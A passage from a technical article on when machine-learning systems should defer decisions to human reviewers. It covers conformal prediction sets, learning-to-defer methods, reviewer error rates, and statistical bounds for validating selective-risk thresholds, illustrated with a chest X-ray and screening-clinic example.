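| COVID-19 | 4% | 10 / 100 | 7 / 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 2% | 9 / 90 | 6 / 60 | 6 / 60 | 0 |

Additional testing plays the part of deferral. It has a moderate cost for healthy patients and a small one for sick patients, and it is never disastrous. With α = 10% and the set {normal}, the rules compare these figures:

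| Rule | Losses | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min (worst loss in the set) | either version | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 | no action |
| Wang and Dobriban's rule | first | 1 | 8 | 8 | 6 | no action |
| Wang and Dobriban's rule | tenfold | 10 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 6 | testing |
| Expected loss | first | 0.98 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.6 | no action |
| Expected loss | tenfold | 9.8 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 5.6 | testing |

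The max-min choice is no action under either version, because it depends only on the row for normal lungs. Lowering α to 5% changes the choice to testing. By the stated probabilities, a set then needs at least three of the four diagnoses to reach 95%, so it must include pneumonia or COVID-19, and the worst result of no action within the set is at least 10.

Wang and Dobriban's rule and ordinary expected loss both respond to the higher stakes. As the penalties for serious mismatches rise, minimizing expected loss favors testing once they reach 5.7 times their original values, and Wang and Dobriban's rule does so at 6 times. If the probabilities are sound and the losses reflect the real harm, minimizing expected loss is already cautious enough for this patient.

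The two criteria can lead to different decisions when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose an overconfident model gives this patient 98% for normal lungs and 1% each for pneumonia and COVID-19. Under the tenfold losses, the calculated expected loss is 2 for no action and 5.9 for testing, so the clinic sends the patient home. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, which still allows a 10% chance that the diagnosis is outside the set, the clinic tests the patient.

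This protection can make the rule too cautious. Under the tenfold losses, taking no action has a worst-case expected loss of 100α even when the set is {normal}, while testing has a loss of 6. Whenever α is above 6%, the rule therefore selects testing, even for a patient whose lungs are normal with a probability of 99.99%. It also selects testing for every other possible set. A clinic that wants the model to decide some cases has to choose a smaller α or find a better estimate of the probability outside the set.

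### Tests on X-rays, films and road scenes

Kiyani and colleagues tested their method, Risk-Averse Calibration, on a public collection of chest X-rays with the same four diagnoses. They compared it with best response, which recalibrates the model's probabilities and then maximises expected utility. In COVID-19 cases, best response chose no action over 60% of the time. With α at 2%, the risk-averse method reduced this to under 10%, while lowering average utility by less than 5%.

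This trade-off looks so good partly because of flaws in the model. Under these utilities, "no action" has a higher expected utility than testing only if the probability of normal lungs is at least 54%. The recalibrated model must therefore have given most of the COVID-19 patients at least a 54% probability of normal lungs. A model that better separated COVID-19 patients from healthy ones would have made fewer such mistakes under best response too. The average utility already includes the harm to untreated COVID-19 patients, as measured by the utility table. Anyone who finds a 60% failure rate intolerable therefore has reason to doubt the table, which values a missed COVID-19 case at only ten points less than a correct decision.

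The second test used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service. The utility of recommending a film was the user's rating minus 3, so a five-star film gained 2 and a one-star film lost 2. Not recommending it had a utility of 0. With α at 5%, the risk-averse method recommended 75% fewer films that users rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower. This trade-off is harder to justify for many low-stakes decisions, although Kiyani and colleagues argue that bad recommendations can make users lose trust in a service.

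Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment over 20 random splits of the data. They counted a critical mistake when a method chose the worst possible action for a patient's condition. With the original losses, their method had a slightly higher average loss than Risk-Averse Calibration but made fewer critical mistakes. Best response had the lowest average loss but made many more critical mistakes. With the tenfold losses, the average loss of Risk-Averse Calibration rose sharply as α increased. Wang and Dobriban's method had a much lower average loss, close to that of best response, and made almost no critical mistakes. For α above 6%, the loss table makes their method test everyone, which rules out critical mistakes because testing is never the worst action.

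Their other test used photographs from a driving dataset. An object detector estimated whether there was something close ahead, to the left or to the right, and the system could continue, turn left, turn right or stop. A collision had a loss of 60, and stopping had a loss of 6 on a clear road and 2 on a blocked one. The method matched or beat every alternative on average loss for all values of α. When both rules used the same standard conformal sets, Wang and Dobriban's had lower losses than max-min once α reached 3%. This is because max-min always continues if the set contains only "all clear", while Wang and Dobriban's rule assigns a loss of 60α to continuing and stops once α exceeds 10%. The test used single photographs and invented losses, so it checks the decision rule but provides little evidence about driving.

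### Cases that arrive over time

If conditions change from month to month, a threshold from last year's patients may no longer give 90% coverage. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, adapt the approach to this situation. Their method keeps an offset b that makes all the sets larger or smaller, and updates it after each case t:

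b(t + 1) = b(t) + η · (e(t) − α),

where e(t) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With α = 10%, one miss enlarges the sets by as much as nine successes shrink them. After T cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most a constant divided by T, whatever the data.

The method also estimates a separate probability for each answer outside the set, instead of assuming that the worst of them has probability α. It starts with the model's probability for each answer and raises the estimate if that answer occurs more often than expected. This should reduce needless caution when the model's confidence is justified.

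Wang and colleagues tested the method on electricity price spikes in South Australia, consumer complaints to a US regulator, air pollution in Beijing and floods on the Mississippi. On all four datasets, it had a lower average loss than every method they compared it with, including best response.

Long-run coverage is a weak guarantee by itself. A system can reach 90% coverage by including every possible answer in its set on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. The updates also require the true answer after each decision. A river gauge provides it within days, but a clinic that sends a patient home may not learn for a year whether it missed something.

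### An average guarantee, and losses that someone must supply

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over patients, not for each patient. If 90% of the people who attend a clinic are healthy, giving everyone the set {normal} achieves 90% coverage and misses every sick patient. In a screening programme where 1% have the disease, the same set achieves 99% coverage and still misses every case. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. No method can guarantee coverage for each patient without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

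This matters for Wang and Dobriban's formula because their theory assumes that the set contains the truth with probability 1 − α for each patient. In practice they use sets that meet this guarantee only on average across patients, and they rely on experiments to show that the decisions are still good. For an unusual kind of patient, the probability that the truth lies outside the set could be far higher than α, and the calculated worst case would then be too low.

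An average guarantee can also allow a high error rate among the cases that the model decides itself. Suppose a clinic uses α = 10% for 1,000 patients, sends 200 home and refers the other 800 for testing. The guarantee allows about 100 misses, and all of them could be among the 200 sent home. Kiyani and colleagues suggest separate guarantees for each group of patients, each true condition or each action, but leave them to future work. A guarantee for each action is the most relevant to deferral because it would limit errors among the patients sent home.

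Both methods also need the losses in advance. Kiyani and colleagues drew up their X-ray utilities with AI assistance, and list errors in them as a topic for further research. Max-min is less sensitive to such errors because it depends only on which of two results is worse. Wang and Dobriban's rule uses the size of the difference, so it can respond to a tenfold penalty, but a wrong figure can more easily lead it to a bad decision.

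### Prediction sets as advice to people

A clinic can also show the set to a doctor and leave the decision to them. Hullman and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the doctor should use it. With calibrated probabilities, the doctor could choose the action with the lowest expected loss. But a set does not indicate which of its members is more likely, so a doctor who wants to minimise the average loss has no single best way to use it.

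In studies that Hullman and colleagues describe, some participants who were given a set of possible answers chose an answer first and then checked whether it was in the set, while others considered only the answers in the set. Clinicians said they would use such sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital.

A set's 95% coverage is an average over all patients, so it may not hold among those who get a particular set. Suppose a doctor initially gives conditions A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage. Dividing 95% between B and C in their original proportions would give them 63% and 32%, and leave 5% for A. But A could be much more common than 5% among patients who get this set. A doctor with information the model did not use, such as the patient's history, has a further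 reason not to assume that the 95% applies to this patient.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of conformal sets. In the main experiment, 450 people recognised objects in photographs, identified emotions in online comments or classified names in sentences. They received either no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal set with the same coverage. The conformal sets contained between 1.7 and 2.5 answers on average. People who saw them were more accurate than people without help, and more accurate on all three tasks than people who saw three answers. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three answers. When Cresswell and colleagues made the conformal sets slightly larger, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

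The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time on the emotion task, so people would have done better to accept it every time. The same was true of the task with names. People were more accurate than the model only on the photographs, which they saw for about a fifth of a second. On some kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets, people did worse with its help than without it.

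The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, which meant the model was confident. A deferral system would usually decide those cases itself and send the reviewer the ones with larger sets, where people were less accurate and the sets helped them less. The overall benefit in the trial may therefore overstate how much sets would help a reviewer who sees only deferred cases. The tasks required no specialist knowledge, so doctors might also respond differently.

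Other evidence also suggests that the benefits are modest. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which sets had their largest advantage on images unlike the model's training data. Even on those images, people were only 4 percentage points more accurate with sets than with a list of the model's top answers and their probabilities. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets for images of cervical cells with the labels that several experts had given each image. The sets reliably contained the true class, but they often included classes that the experts considered unlikely, which a reviewer would have to spend time ruling out.

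## Deciding whether the reviewer would do better

In most of the examples so far, the reviewer never made a mistake, so the penalty for deferring was fixed and the clinic only had to estimate how likely the model was to be wrong. Real reviewers miss diseases too, and they do worse on some patients than on others. The clinic therefore has to compare the model's chance of error with the reviewer's for each patient.

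### The optimal rule

Suppose that all errors are equally bad and a review costs nothing. Let Y be the true answer for case x, and M the answer the reviewer would give. If the model decides, its best choice is the most probable answer, and it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(Y = y | x). If the reviewer decides, the probability of an error is 1 − P(M = Y | x). The system makes the fewest errors by taking the smaller of the two in every case, so it should defer when

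P(M = Y | x) > max over y of P(Y = y | x).

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that this rule is optimal. When some errors are worse than others, the system instead defers if the reviewer's expected loss on the case, plus the cost of the review, is below the expected loss of the model's best action. *Predict Responsibly* shows that the older approach, which assigns the same penalty to every rejection, is the special case in which the reviewer's loss never varies.

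Whether a model should defer depends on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. *Predict Responsibly* gives the example of a model that often fails to recognise melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these patients to a doctor, but if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, they are better off with the model's uncertain answer. A model with 90% confidence should still defer if the reviewer is right about such cases 99% of the time and a review costs little.

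### The screening example with a fallible reviewer

Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the patients who have the disease and wrongly recalls 5% of those who do not. A missed disease still costs 100, a needless recall 5 and a review 2. The expected loss from deferring a patient with probability of disease p is then

2 + 0.10 · 100p + 0.05 · 5(1 − p) = 2.25 + 9.75p.

The average loss is still 100p for clearing the patient and 5(1 − p) for recalling them. Deferral has a lower average loss than clearing when p is above 2.25/90.25, or about 0.025, and a lower average loss than recalling when p is below 2.75/14.75, or about 0.186. With a perfect reviewer, deferral was the best choice when p was between 0.02 and 0.60.

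The lower edge hardly moves, because very few patients near 2% risk have a disease for the reviewer to miss. The upper edge falls a long way, because a deferred patient at 40% risk has a 4% chance of having the disease and being cleared by the reviewer. Recalling the patient immediately avoids that error.

The clinic now defers patients 1 to 4 and recalls the other six, at an expected cost of 29.9. Keeping the old band would cost 33.7. Recalling everyone still costs 35, but reviewing everyone now costs 51.8, up from 20. The next table shows how the band depends on the reviewer.

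| Diseases the reviewer misses | Healthy patients the reviewer recalls | Clear below | Recall above | Deferred, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 60% | 8 |
| 0% | 5% | 2.2% | 58% | 8 |
| 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 18.6% | 4 |
| 20% | 5% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 3 |
| 40% | 5% | 3.7% | 6.1% | 1 |

If the reviewer missed more than about 53% of diseases, the band would close and no patient would be worth deferring.

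The model's prediction is least certain for patient 8, at 40%. The reviewer would be right about this patient 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the model, so the clinic should defer if all errors are equally bad. But under the clinic's losses, a recall has an expected loss of 3, and the reviewer's mistakes alone have an expected loss of 4.15. The clinic should therefore recall patient 8 even if the review itself added no loss. A reviewer who is right far more often than the model can still be the worse choice if enough of the reviewer's errors are missed diseases.

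Part of this loss depends on how cautious the reviewer is, and the clinic may be able to change that. Suppose the clinic explains the losses from each kind of error, and the reviewer then recalls patients more readily, missing only 2% of diseases but wrongly recalling 20% of healthy patients. The expected loss from deferring becomes 3 + p, the band widens to 3–33%, and the expected loss for the ten patients falls to 27.

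The reviewer's errors have a larger effect on worst-case rules. Minimax switches from deferring everyone to recalling everyone once the reviewer can miss a disease. It still recalls everyone if we average over the reviewer's errors and take the worst case only over the diagnosis, because deferring a patient who has the disease then has an average loss of 12, while the loss from a recall is never more than 5. Under CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes, applied to one patient at a time, the clinic also stops deferring. It clears patients whose probability of disease is below 0.25% and recalls everyone else.

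Deferring is still the best choice under the distributionally robust rule for the patient whose risk lies between 0.5% and 5%. The largest expected loss from deferring rises from 2 to 2.74, well below that from clearing or recalling. So a clinic that wants more caution than the average-case rule provides will not necessarily want more human review.

### Training a system to make the comparison

The clinic could apply the band with one miss rate and one false-recall rate for all patients. Learning to defer goes further and estimates, from records of past decisions, which kinds of case the reviewer handles well. *Predict Responsibly* trains the model and the rejector together to minimise the total of

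(1 − s) · (model's loss) + s · (reviewer's loss),

where s is 1 if the system defers the case and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, and a small step usually leaves an all-or-nothing s unchanged, so it gives no indication of which direction is better. The method therefore replaces s with a probability of deferral during training.

Mozannar and Sontag tried their own version of this method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the system learned never to defer. During training, the model's loss fell towards zero while the reviewer's stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

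Their alternative is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimise and leads to the same decisions. In the clinic's case, one network would output three probabilities, q(clear), q(recall) and q(defer). For each past patient, every action gets a weight equal to the cost of the most expensive action minus its own cost. The loss is

−Σ weight(a) · log q(a), summing over the actions a.

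With the clinic's costs, the weights are:

| Past patient | Clear | Recall | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease, reviewer found it | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Has the disease, reviewer missed it | 2 | 102 | 0 |
| Healthy, reviewer cleared them | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Healthy, reviewer recalled them | 7 | 2 | 0 |

At the minimum, each q is proportional to the action's average weight among similar patients, so the action with the lowest expected loss has the largest q. For patients at 10% risk, q would be about 44% for defer, 39% for recall and 18% for clear.

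Researchers call a surrogate with this property consistent. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that when the network is limited, minimising several of these consistent losses may fail to find a model and rejector that together make no errors, even if the family of models in use contains such a pair.

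A simpler method is to train one model to predict the diagnosis and another to predict whether the reviewer will be right, then compare their probabilities. This is consistent too, but the first model uses part of its limited capacity on cases that the reviewer would handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag simulated a reviewer who was good at one of two groups, using models limited to straight decision boundaries. Joint training raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when the classifier ignored the training cases that the reviewer got right. With the standard loss, joint training was no better than the two separate models.

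Another test used answers from real people, who labelled the photographs correctly about 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% and the separate models 95.1%, so the separate models did no better than sending every photograph to a person. But the joint system decided only 52% of the photographs itself, compared with 79% for the separate models, and the test did not penalise it for asking people more often. On a collection of tweets, with simulated reviewers, the two methods performed about equally.

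#### Estimating the reviewer's chance of being right

When all errors are equally bad, the surrogate is simpler. The network has one output for each answer and one for deferral, and training rewards a higher deferral output whenever the reviewer was right. If the reviewer's true chance of being right is r, the best deferral output is q = r/(1 + r). A designer can recover r as q/(1 − q).

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) points out that this estimate is above 1 whenever q is above one half. In a simulation with photographs, the estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of test cases. Capping the estimates at 1 still left an expected calibration error of 7.6 percentage points.

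The proposed remedy is to train a separate yes-or-no output for each answer, and another for whether the reviewer is right. The reviewer output is always between 0 and 1, and its calibration error was 3.0 points. Accuracy did not suffer, although the probabilities for the different answers no longer add up to 1. The clinic would also need to know the reviewer's miss rate and false-recall rate separately. A single probability of being right treats both errors alike, which would wrongly send patient 8 to the reviewer.

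#### Keeping the existing model

Joint training requires the developer to retrain the model, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for a clinic that bought its model from a supplier. Two-stage methods train only the rejector. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimal rule for this case, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of a review.

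Their own method uses two reweighted versions of the data, one mostly of cases the model handles well and the other mostly of cases the reviewer handles well. It defers a case that is much more typical of the second version. In their tests, the method was competitive with others and more robust when they corrupted the data, and the designer could change the share of deferred cases without full retraining. A two-stage method cannot train the model to specialise in the cases the reviewer finds hard, so it gives up the main advantage of joint training.

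### Knowledge the rejector cannot see

Every method so far assumes that the rejector can determine from a case whether the reviewer would do better than the model. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, work out how much information it needs for this. They assume the person and the model are each calibrated for some way of sorting cases into groups. Finer groups represent more detailed knowledge, and someone who puts all cases into one group knows only the overall rates.

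By their theorem, a calibrated rejector makes the best possible choices exactly when its groups are fine enough to separate the cases the person should decide from all the others. The more detailed the person's expertise, the more finely the rejector may have to sort cases. At the extreme, the rejector would have to encode nearly everything the person knows, and the clinic could use the rejector itself to make the diagnosis.

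The problem is worse if the reviewer uses information that never reaches the system. Suppose 1,000 patients have scans that look identical to the model, which is right about 80% of them. Half have informative medical histories, and with those the reviewer is right 99% of the time. For the other half, the reviewer is right only 55% of the time. Because the scans are identical and the reviewer's average accuracy is 77%, the rejector leaves all 1,000 patients to the model, with 80% accuracy. Sending only the patients with informative histories to the reviewer would raise accuracy to 89.5%. More training on the scans cannot close this gap, which disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the model or the reviewer is more accurate.

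The theorem also suggests a partial solution. The rejector has to identify which patients to send, but it doesn't need the contents of their histories. If the clinic's system records only that a patient has earlier scans on file, and this separates the two halves, the rejector can make the right choice without reading the scans. Nalisnick and colleagues also recommend giving the rejector the model's own probabilities as an input, which many systems leave out.

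The clinic could also combine the model's and the reviewer's opinions instead of choosing between them. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's given the true diagnosis, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of disease by 0.90/0.05 = 18 when the reviewer would recall the patient, and by 0.10/0.95 = 0.105 when the reviewer would clear them. Patient 2's risk goes from 10% to either 67% or 1.2%, so the review determines whether to recall them. Patient 8's risk becomes either 92% or 6.6%. Both are above the 4.8% at which a recall becomes worthwhile, so the review can't change the decision, and the clinic has no reason to pay for it.

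Combining the reviewer's and the model's predictions works well when one has information the other lacks, but it counts evidence twice when both look at the same things. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on photographs that people and a model had both classified, and the best-calibrated version of the model never gave the best combined predictions. It did give the best ones in a test on skin lesions, where simulated people saw only the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location. The theorem about rejectors has less practical support, because Nalisnick and colleagues did not test it on real reviewers and it assumes calibration that is hard to verify.

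### When the model is better on average

A model that is more accurate than the reviewer overall can still gain from deferring some cases. The limit on that gain is simple:

best possible accuracy = model's accuracy + share of cases the model gets wrong and the reviewer gets right.

If a model is right 98% of the time, deferring to a reviewer can raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and by less if the reviewer fails on the same cases.

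The reviewer's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide. The band from 2.5% to 18.6% rests on the assumption that the reviewer misses 10% of diseased patients whatever probability the model gives them. But diseased patients to whom the model gives only a 10% probability of disease probably have faint signs on the scan, and a reviewer looking at the same scan may miss many of them too. If the miss rate among these patients is 40%, the band shrinks to between 3.7% and 6.1%. The clinic should measure the reviewer's miss rate on patients in or near the band, where it will probably be higher than in the whole population.

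As models improve, they will make fewer of the errors that a careful person with the same scan would have caught. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a person can beat the best possible predictor built on the system's data only by knowing something the data leave out. The most lasting reason to involve a reviewer is therefore their access to other information, such as a conversation with the patient or an earlier test. But the rejector lacks this information, which makes it hard to choose the right cases for review. If the clinic enters more of it into the system, the rejector improves, but the model can use it too and the reviewer's advantage shrinks.

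In the screening example, a second opinion from someone less accurate than the model can be worth getting if the two tend to make mistakes on different patients. A reviewer who is more accurate overall but repeats the model's mistakes adds very little.

### Learned deferral compared with plain thresholds

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared the two approaches on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to detect glaucoma, a disease that gradually destroys nerve fibres. About 3% of the images showed the disease. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

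They tested two learned methods. In the first, a single network chose one of the two diagnoses or deferred. They trained it with a newer loss that has both theoretical guarantees described above. In the second, a small network made the same choice from the outputs of an ensemble. The five alternatives measured uncertainty using the softmax probability, an ensemble of ten networks, SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian neural network, and deferred a case when the uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

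The comparison measured each system's balanced accuracy on the images it kept, which is the average of its accuracy on glaucoma and its accuracy on healthy eyes. Balanced accuracy should rise as a system defers more of its likely errors. It did with the softmax, SWAG and Bayesian methods, but it fell steadily with dropout. With the two learned methods, it rose at first, then fell once one of them deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%.

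The two-stage method had learned a shortcut of mostly deferring images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Signs of glaucoma were probably an easy substitute for the likelihood of error, because the disease was rare and the method recognised only 44% of cases when it deferred nothing. The patients who most need review are those with glaucoma whom the model would call healthy, and deferring the recognisable cases does not get these patients to a doctor.

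The learned methods were also hard to adjust. To change the share of deferred images, Wundram and Baumgartner had to retrain the system with a different cost, and small changes in the cost caused large jumps in that share. The Bayesian network was similarly hard to adjust, because its uncertainty values differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

They then added blur or random noise to the test images. Blur did little harm to most methods. Under moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still deferred the right images, and the two-stage method tended to defer images it had classified correctly. With the one-stage method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led to fewer deferrals. None of the models classified photographs from a camera absent from the training data well enough for a meaningful comparison. The noise results are therefore weak evidence about new equipment,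 and the same caution applies to fraud detection, where criminals change their methods.

This study tests one kind of learned deferral more severely than it tests the general idea. The training losses included a fixed penalty for deferring but no reviewer's decisions, so the learned systems could only predict their own errors, which uncertainty measures already do. The study therefore did not test the main argument for learning to defer, which is that a system can discover where a particular reviewer is strong. It also covered only two learned methods and one collection of images.

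Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, compared a small model with its fallback, which was a larger model rather than a person. The small model read reports of randomised trials and decided whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. It was right on 92.7% of 1,218 questions, while the larger model, which had no training for this task, was right on 87.5%. The table gives the combined accuracy for different ways of choosing a share of the questions to pass to the larger model.

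| Share deferred | Small model least confident | Learned rule | At random | Larger model most confident | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.35% | 93.35% | 92.18% | 92.69% | 95.73% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.63% | 91.66% | 92.61% | 95.73% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 89.66% | 91.14% | 92.45% | 95.73% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 87.77% | 90.11% | 92.61% | 95.73% |

The learned rule was never detectably better or worse than a plain confidence threshold, and the 95% intervals rule out a difference of more than half a percentage point. The rule had little to learn from, because the larger model was right where the small one was wrong on only 37 questions, while the small model was right where the larger one was wrong on 100.

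At the higher deferral rates, sending the small model's least confident answers to the larger model was worse than choosing which to send at random. The 365 questions on which the small model was least confident were hard for both models, but it still beat the larger model on them by about 10 percentage points, twice its overall lead. Deferring the questions on which the larger model was most confident avoided nearly all of this loss, which confirms that the fallback's chance of being right matters as much as the original model's. But this method doesn't reduce the number of questions the larger model has to answer, because it must answer all of them before any can be chosen.

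These results favour starting with a threshold. A clinic can derive one from its costs and the reviewer's measured error rates, and it can move the threshold without retraining anything. Learned deferral is worth trying when the reviewer is much better at some recognisable kinds of case than others and the clinic has thousands of past decisions with known outcomes. It should replace the threshold only if it does better on new cases.

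### Uncertain rejectors and several reviewers

A rejector is a model, and it can be wrong about who would do better. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the rejector output a prediction set instead of a single choice. If the set contains only "defer" or only "do not defer", the system acts on it. If it contains both, there isn't enough evidence to tell who would do better. In experiments on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection, using this uncertainty made decisions safer. In the screening example, a clinic could recall patients whose set contains both options or send their cases to two reviewers.

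With several reviewers, the system must also decide whom to ask. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, do this without training a rejector. The model produces a conformal prediction set, and if the set has one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the system asks the person who has been best at telling the answers in the set apart in the past. If the set is {cat, dog}, someone who confuses trucks with cars but never cats with dogs is a good choice. When a new person joins, the system needs only a record of their past answers.

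On two collections of photographs, the method reached accuracies of up to 99.6% and 99.4%, at most about 1 percentage point above the better of the model alone and the best available person. It also spread the work, so that each person consulted answered up to 11 times fewer questions than if the system had always asked the most accurate person. These results are somewhat optimistic because Bary and colleagues report them at the miss rate that gave the highest accuracy. Also, in the second collection, people saw distorted photographs while the models saw clean ones.

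Reviewers may differ in their fees and in how much extra information helps them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the reviewer and the information together. For each reviewer, the system finds which extra information, if any, gives the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and fees. It then picks the reviewer with the lowest loss. Suppose a general radiologist has an expected loss of 5 with or without the patient's earlier scans, while a specialist has a loss of 6 without them and 4 with them, including the fee for fetching them. The clinic should fetch the scans and ask the specialist, although the radiologist would be the better choice without them.

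Multiplying separate losses for choosing a reviewer and for deciding whether to get extra information can train the system to pick the worse reviewer. In one of the paper's examples, the first reviewer has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and the second has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first is better because the system can skip the information. But the combined loss gives scores of 0.60 and 0.40, so the system picks the second reviewer because of the 0.90 penalty, which it would never incur.

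### When reviewers have a backlog

A fixed price per review ignores the fact that one deferral can delay the next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the expected cost of this delay to the price. The best policy defers an answer when the model's accuracy on such answers is below

1 − (full cost of a deferral) / (cost of an error),

and this threshold falls as the backlog grows. In their experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and each step of waiting 0.03, and reviewers had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each step. The threshold could then never exceed 69%. If reviewers had dealt with every case immediately, it would have been 75%.

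If a backlog raises the full cost of a review from 2 to 3, the band for the fallible reviewer narrows from 2.5–18.6% to 3.6–11.9%. At a cost of 4, it almost disappears. A clinic that uses the same band every day will therefore defer too many patients on busy days.

Saketos and colleagues also address a problem that arises when a system learns its own accuracy while in use. The system receives the right answer only for the cases it defers. If a confidence level happens to look reliable early on, the system stops deferring cases at that level, and the mistake may never be detected. Their method therefore uses a low estimate of accuracy for each confidence level and raises it only as reviews come in.

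On medical exam questions, the models' confidence was almost uninformative. Even when all 20 of a model's attempts at a question agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one. Treating the confidence as the probability of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of the paper's method.

Their analysis assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer made mistakes, the system would learn from them as if they were correct answers, and would mark the model wrong in cases where it was right. A clinic that uses reviews to update its thresholds therefore needs to confirm some diagnoses another way, such as by biopsy or later follow-up. It could also use those confirmed diagnoses to check whether reviewers become less accurate when most of their cases are hard.

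## Setting the threshold and proving that it holds

A clinic can calculate its thresholds from the costs of errors and review, but they are only as good as the probabilities and reviewer error rates behind them. Before the model decides real cases, the clinic should check the whole system on past cases with known answers. If the clinic has capped selective risk instead of assigning a cost to review, it also needs such cases to find the threshold.

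### The curve of risk against acceptance

An analyst can lower the threshold step by step and plot selective risk against the acceptance rate. For the ten patients, the curve has six points.

| Confidence at least | Acceptance rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 85% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 90% | 22.2% |
| 60% | 100% | 30% |

No threshold accepts exactly 60% or 70% of these patients, because patients 5, 6 and 7 have the same confidence, so a threshold accepts either all three or none. The left end of such a curve is unreliable because it depends on very few cases.

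The height of the curve is an average over all accepted cases, so it understates the risk of those accepted only when the threshold is lowered. The figures that Allahyar and colleagues report imply that only about 84% of the answers added by lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 are correct, although 95.0% of all accepted answers are still correct.

The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates. For the ten patients it is about 8%, if we break ties at random. It would be 6.5% if the model made the same three errors but ranked all its correct answers first, and would average 30% if the model ranked its answers at random. The area therefore depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a very accurate model can have a small area even if its confidence is nearly useless.

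A smaller area does not guarantee a lower risk at the acceptance rate the clinic will use. Here are the selective risks of two invented models:

| Acceptance rate | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Model B | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 20% | 7.8% |

Model A has the better average across acceptance rates. But if the clinic plans to accept predictions for 80% of 1,000 patients, model A makes 96 errors and model B makes 80. Model A is better only at acceptance rates the clinic won't use, so the clinic should compare the models near 80%.

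### Choose, freeze, test

The clinic chooses its threshold on a set of development cases. The threshold that performs best on those cases does so partly by luck, so its error rate there is too optimistic. The clinic then freezes the model, the threshold and any correction to the model's probabilities, and tests the system once on fresh cases. If the system fails, the clinic can change it, but must test the new version on another set of fresh cases.

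Suppose the clinic has 1,000 fresh cases, and the frozen system accepts 600 of them and gets 6 wrong. The observed selective risk is 1%. The true rate could be higher, because a worse system might also make only six errors in 600 cases if it were lucky. The 95% upper bound is the error rate b at which that much luck would have a probability of just 5%:

Σ C(600, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)⁶⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to 6,

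where C(600, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of 600. The solution is b = 1.96%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use this formula and note that no tighter bound is possible in this setting. A clinic that calculates its bound this way will set it too low in at most 5% of such tests.

The clinic can therefore claim a selective risk below 2%, but not below 1%. To prove a risk below 1% with 600 accepted cases, the clinic could have at most one error among them. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass that test only about 20% of the time. With 1,200 accepted cases, the test would allow up to six errors.

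### Why trying many thresholds breaks the bound

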